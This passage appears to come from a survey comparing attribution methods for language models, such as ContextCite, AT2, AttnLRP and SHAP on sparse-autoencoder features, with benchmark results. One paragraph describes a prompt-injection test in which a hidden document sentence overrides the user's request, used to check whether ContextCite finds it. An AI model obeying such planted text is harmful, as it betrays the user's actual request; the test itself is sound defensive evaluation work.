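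Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. Their score for a token is

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ].

The second probability is an average over every token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. A language model can supply these replacements itself, whereas filling gaps in a photograph with realistic content takes a second model. Computing the exact average takes a lot of computation because a vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens. The experiments covered only seven prompts and models with fewer than two billion parameters.

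In one of their cases, a token has little to do with the word it belongs to. Llama 3.2 1B splits "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" got a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place, including "entence", would have made the response more probable. When the researchers changed "Passage" to the nonsense word "Passentence", the model's answer became more coherent.

Language models also produce long outputs. An explanation usually concerns the probability of the whole response, or of one sentence in it, so the user needs to measure how that probability changes when the prompt changes. Shilpika and colleagues note that token probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Estimating the probability by rerunning the prompt and counting matches is impractical, because a 50-token response in which each token had a probability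 of 0.8 would recur only about once in 70,000 tries. Many leading models are available only through such interfaces, so even the black-box methods below may not be usable on them.

### Text classifiers, 2020 to 2024

Early comparisons used text classifiers. Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested gradient methods against occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling on three datasets and three kinds of network. They measured faithfulness by masking the words each method scored highest. Gradient methods did best overall, but that result also reflected agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

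In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts, words that determined the label, in the training texts and checked whether saliency maps ranked those words first. Ranking words by the size of the plain gradient worked very well on BERT, a transformer, while some popular configurations of saliency methods failed even on the simplest shortcuts. This test is better evidence for gradients than the masking test because it removes nothing from the text.

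*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen and colleagues, 2024) found two removal methods the most faithful. One was leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, which removes one part at a time, and the other was a search over masks. The paper used models trained to tolerate masked words, so masking no longer produced off-distribution inputs. This training makes the test more trustworthy, but the test still masks words, as those two methods do.

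### ContextCite

More recent methods try to identify which parts of a prompt led a model to write a particular statement. The prompt typically consists of a question and some documents, called the context, and the method scores each sentence in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues aim to find the sentences that caused the statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If the model wrote the statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score.

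Their black-box method, ContextCite, is close to LIME:

1. Remove each sentence with probability one half, and compute the probability p of the original statement given what is left.
2. Convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike a probability.
3. Repeat with other random removals, 32 times in the cheapest version.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, using a lasso to keep only a few sentences. The coefficients are the scores.

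In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Estimating 98 unknowns would generally take more runs, but most statements depend on only a few sentences. Under standard assumptions, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, or about 166 for the average article in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset used in the study.

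They judged the methods on two removal scores. The top-k drop is how much the log-probability of the statement falls when the k highest-scored sentences are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the statement's actual probability and the sum of the remaining sentences' scores, computed over many random removals. It resembles μFidelity, but uses ranks.

The tests covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient size, average attention (how much the model draws on each earlier token) and semantic similarity. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Gradient times input did worse than gradient size, and KernelSHAP's weights did worse than ContextCite's equal weights.

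The gradient baseline was weak. Its scores have no sign, so they can't show that a sentence made the statement less likely, which the LDS penalises. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients or any form of layer-wise relevance propagation. ContextCite, by contrast, fits its scores to the effects of random removals, which is almost exactly what the LDS measures.

A test on prompt injections depends less on the method being evaluated. The researchers hid a sentence in a document that overrode the user's request, kept the cases where the attack worked, and checked whether ContextCite ranked that sentence first. They report that it did in more than 95% of cases, but this seems to hold only when all the cases are pooled. The rate was 99% for 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B, and 90% and 85% for two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini. They did not report results for gradient-based attribution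 on this test.

ContextCite can fail when a fact appears many times. If ten sentences all state it, random removal deletes all ten in only one of every 1,024 runs on average, so 32 runs would probably show no effect and every copy would score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the formula against a few removals it was not fitted to. They also describe a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, which stays in place during the test, so the document that gave his birth year may get no credit for the age.

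Single words are harder to score than sentences. ContextCite had a lower LDS on a dataset where it scored words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words at once. The Sobol method had a similar problem on film reviews. Removing half the text does less damage when whole sentences are removed instead of single words.

### Rival methods and knowledge in the weights

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three later methods. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with shortcuts such as scoring groups of sentences first or running a smaller model in place of the large one. TracLLM searches long contexts by removing parts of them in a similar way. Of the four methods, only TokenShapley computes its scores from the model's hidden states. The top-1 drop in the table is for TyDi QA.

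| Method | LDS, TyDi QA | LDS, HotpotQA | LDS, news summaries | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 38.9 | 99.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 17.3 | 50.2 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 11.2 | 49.8 |

(The LDS columns are for Llama 3 8B.)

The method that reads internals has the lowest LDS on every dataset here, as it did on both Qwen models. This shows only that one method failed, though, and Trinh and colleagues point out that the LDS favors ContextCite and the top-1 drop favors leave-one-out. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out by definition picks the sentence with the largest drop. AttriBoT scored worse than ContextCite on Llama 3 8B, so its shortcuts must have lowered its score considerably there.

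They also tested what happens when a model already knows what the context says. They wrote questions about computer security with six relevant passages each, and trained a copy of each model on the documents behind three of those passages. After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. All four methods ranked the passages very differently after training, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical.

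Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer can score near zero. The low score is correct under the removal definition, because the trained model no longer relies on the passage and removing it changes little. But a user who discards low-scored passages could throw away the evidence for a correct answer, so a tool that shows these scores as citations would mislead people.

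### Learning from attention

AT2 uses internal access to avoid the repeated runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the fact that a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Some heads look at the relevant words and others at apparently unrelated ones, so a plain average mixes useful and useless numbers. AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each head:

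score of a source = Σ θ(head) × attention from that head to the source.

To find the coefficients θ, AT2 removes random tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusts θ until its scores predict the effects of the removals. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new response then requires no removals. Even when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights, it takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass. After about 2,000 explanations, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than ContextCite at 32 runs per explanation.

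Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. For the reasoning model, they also scored the intermediate thoughts it wrote before answering. AT2 consistently beat gradient size and average attention, and roughly matched ContextCite with many removals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than keeping those scored highest using 32 removals per question.

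AT2 learns to predict the same quantity that the researchers use to evaluate it, as Ra-NEM does on images. Its success shows that attention weights can predict the effect of removing text once they are calibrated on many measured removals, but not that reading attention is more faithful than removing text. Internal access here saves queries on each new response, and the resulting maps are about as good as those a black-box user can make.

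### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues in a 2024 paper of the same name, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It needs no removals, either for training or afterwards. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers applied the propagation rules only inside the attention layers and skipped the activation functions in between.

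An attention layer multiplies values, which hold information from each token, by attention weights. Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, contributing 4 to the output. An older approach treats the weight as a constant and credits all 4 to the value. AttnLRP splits the 4 equally between the value and the weight, then passes the weight's share on to the tokens that determined it. So if the word "capital" in a question makes the model attend to "Paris" in a document, "capital" can get some of the credit.

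*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the method of Achtibat and colleagues as gradient times input with altered rules for the gradient. The method therefore takes one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues reported that it was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5.

Splitting the credit for each product equally between its two factors makes the result depend on how the network arranges the calculation. If it multiplies a by b and then by c, c gets half the credit and a and b get a quarter each. If it multiplies b by c first, a gets half. The output is a × b × c in both cases, so the rule lacks implementation invariance. It may describe the network's internal steps, but it can't reliably predict the effect of removing a word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of mismatch.

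### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

New white-box methods for language models usually score best on the tests in the papers that introduce them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and reports the best result on all five of its extra removal scores. One of these is the area under the probability curve as the top-ranked tokens are removed. The paper treats a higher area as better, whereas the usual deletion score treats a lower area as better, so its score presumably measures the size of the drop in probability.

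*DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the top-scored tokens with spaces. Its own method came first or second on every model and dataset. Integrated Gradients caused large drops in accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of hateful posts, by picking out explicit target terms. *DMDIntel* criticizes Integrated Gradients for ignoring the surrounding words. But a map that marks only a slur is faithful if the model bases its decision on that slur alone.

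*ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention on seven models in six languages, and found that results on text also depended on how the test altered the input. The better method varied too. In French on the model LFM2, gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6%, while in German on Qwen, attention scored 82.7% and gradients 80.4%. The choice made less difference on long texts, with a gap of under 2.1 points on full film reviews compared with 11.8 on single sentences. So the common view that gradients are more faithful than attention, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, holds only for some models.

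*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another distortion. Some tests blank out part of each token's embedding, keeping more of it when the token's score is higher. A map that gives every token 0.9 therefore keeps almost the whole text, so the model's answer stays the same and the map does well on the test, even though it doesn't rank any token above another. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

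For models that reason at length before answering, how an explanation handles the generated text may matter more than which attribution method it uses. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to trace influence from the prompt through the intermediate steps. Combining the graph with five existing attribution methods, on two models and two datasets, improved the result in all 40 comparisons.

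The pattern from image classifiers carries over only partly. Methods that measure removals again do well on removal tests, and a simple gradient does worse. On text, gradients do better in known-answer tests. They found planted words in BERT, and gradient attribution was the only kind of internal tool that clearly helped in *Pando*. The largest difference is in computing time. RISE took about 800 times as long as a gradient on ResNet-50. AT2's timings imply that a backward pass takes roughly as long as four forward passes, so ContextCite's 32 runs take only about six times as long as one gradient. ContextCite can also reuse its runs for every sentence of a response, while the gradient needs a new backward pass for each, so the black-box method may well be faster for a response of ten sentences.

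### Features inside the model

All of these comparisons score parts of the text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) instead scores features inside the model and then changes them, a kind of test that can favour methods with access to internals. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

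The language model was GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features at its seventh layer. The researchers trained a small classifier (a probe) to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They explained the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation (measured from a baseline). Then they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

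The importance correlation compares the size of each feature's score with the size of the shift. The directional correlation also accounts for their signs. Both cover 116 features that were active reasonably often.

| Method | Linear probe, importance | Linear probe, direction | Non-linear probe, importance | Non-linear probe, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
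| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | – |

The three methods share one result on the linear probe because they are the same formula there. Each gives feature j the score

wⱼ × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences),

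where wⱼ is the probe's weight. The importance correlation of 0.256 is modest but statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. The directional one is indistinguishable from zero.

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging over sentences destroys information about direction. The formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that the signs of the scores are close to random. The test and background sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so their averages should differ only by chance. If a feature averages 0.31 in the test sentences, its score has the same sign as its weight when the background average is 0.30 and the opposite sign when it is 0.32. The missing directional effect is therefore very little evidence about SHAP or gradients. The weights themselves, which are the plain gradient of a linear probe, had a directional correlation of 0.410.

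The methods could differ on the non-linear probe, a small network with 32 hidden neurons. SHAP and Integrated Gradients again had reliable importance correlations, but the correlation for gradient times activation was not reliable after the correction. None of the three methods was reliable on direction. Correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

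Even the importance results are fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after the correction. The scores also explain the probe, but the test measures GPT-2, which may not use every feature the probe relies on. A perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could therefore do badly on the test.

Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging problem. Among active features, their directional correlation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the non-linear one, better than the averaged scores but still weak. The researchers also edited 200 sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when they added a short clause with an emotional word, but only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they deleted such a word.

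The study cannshow whether white-box methods are more faithful than black-box ones, because its versions of SHAP also use the probe's weights or gradients. Someone who could only query the model couldn't define the features or increase the value of one. Studying these features therefore requires access to the model's internals, but the scores computed with that access were only loosely related to what the features did.
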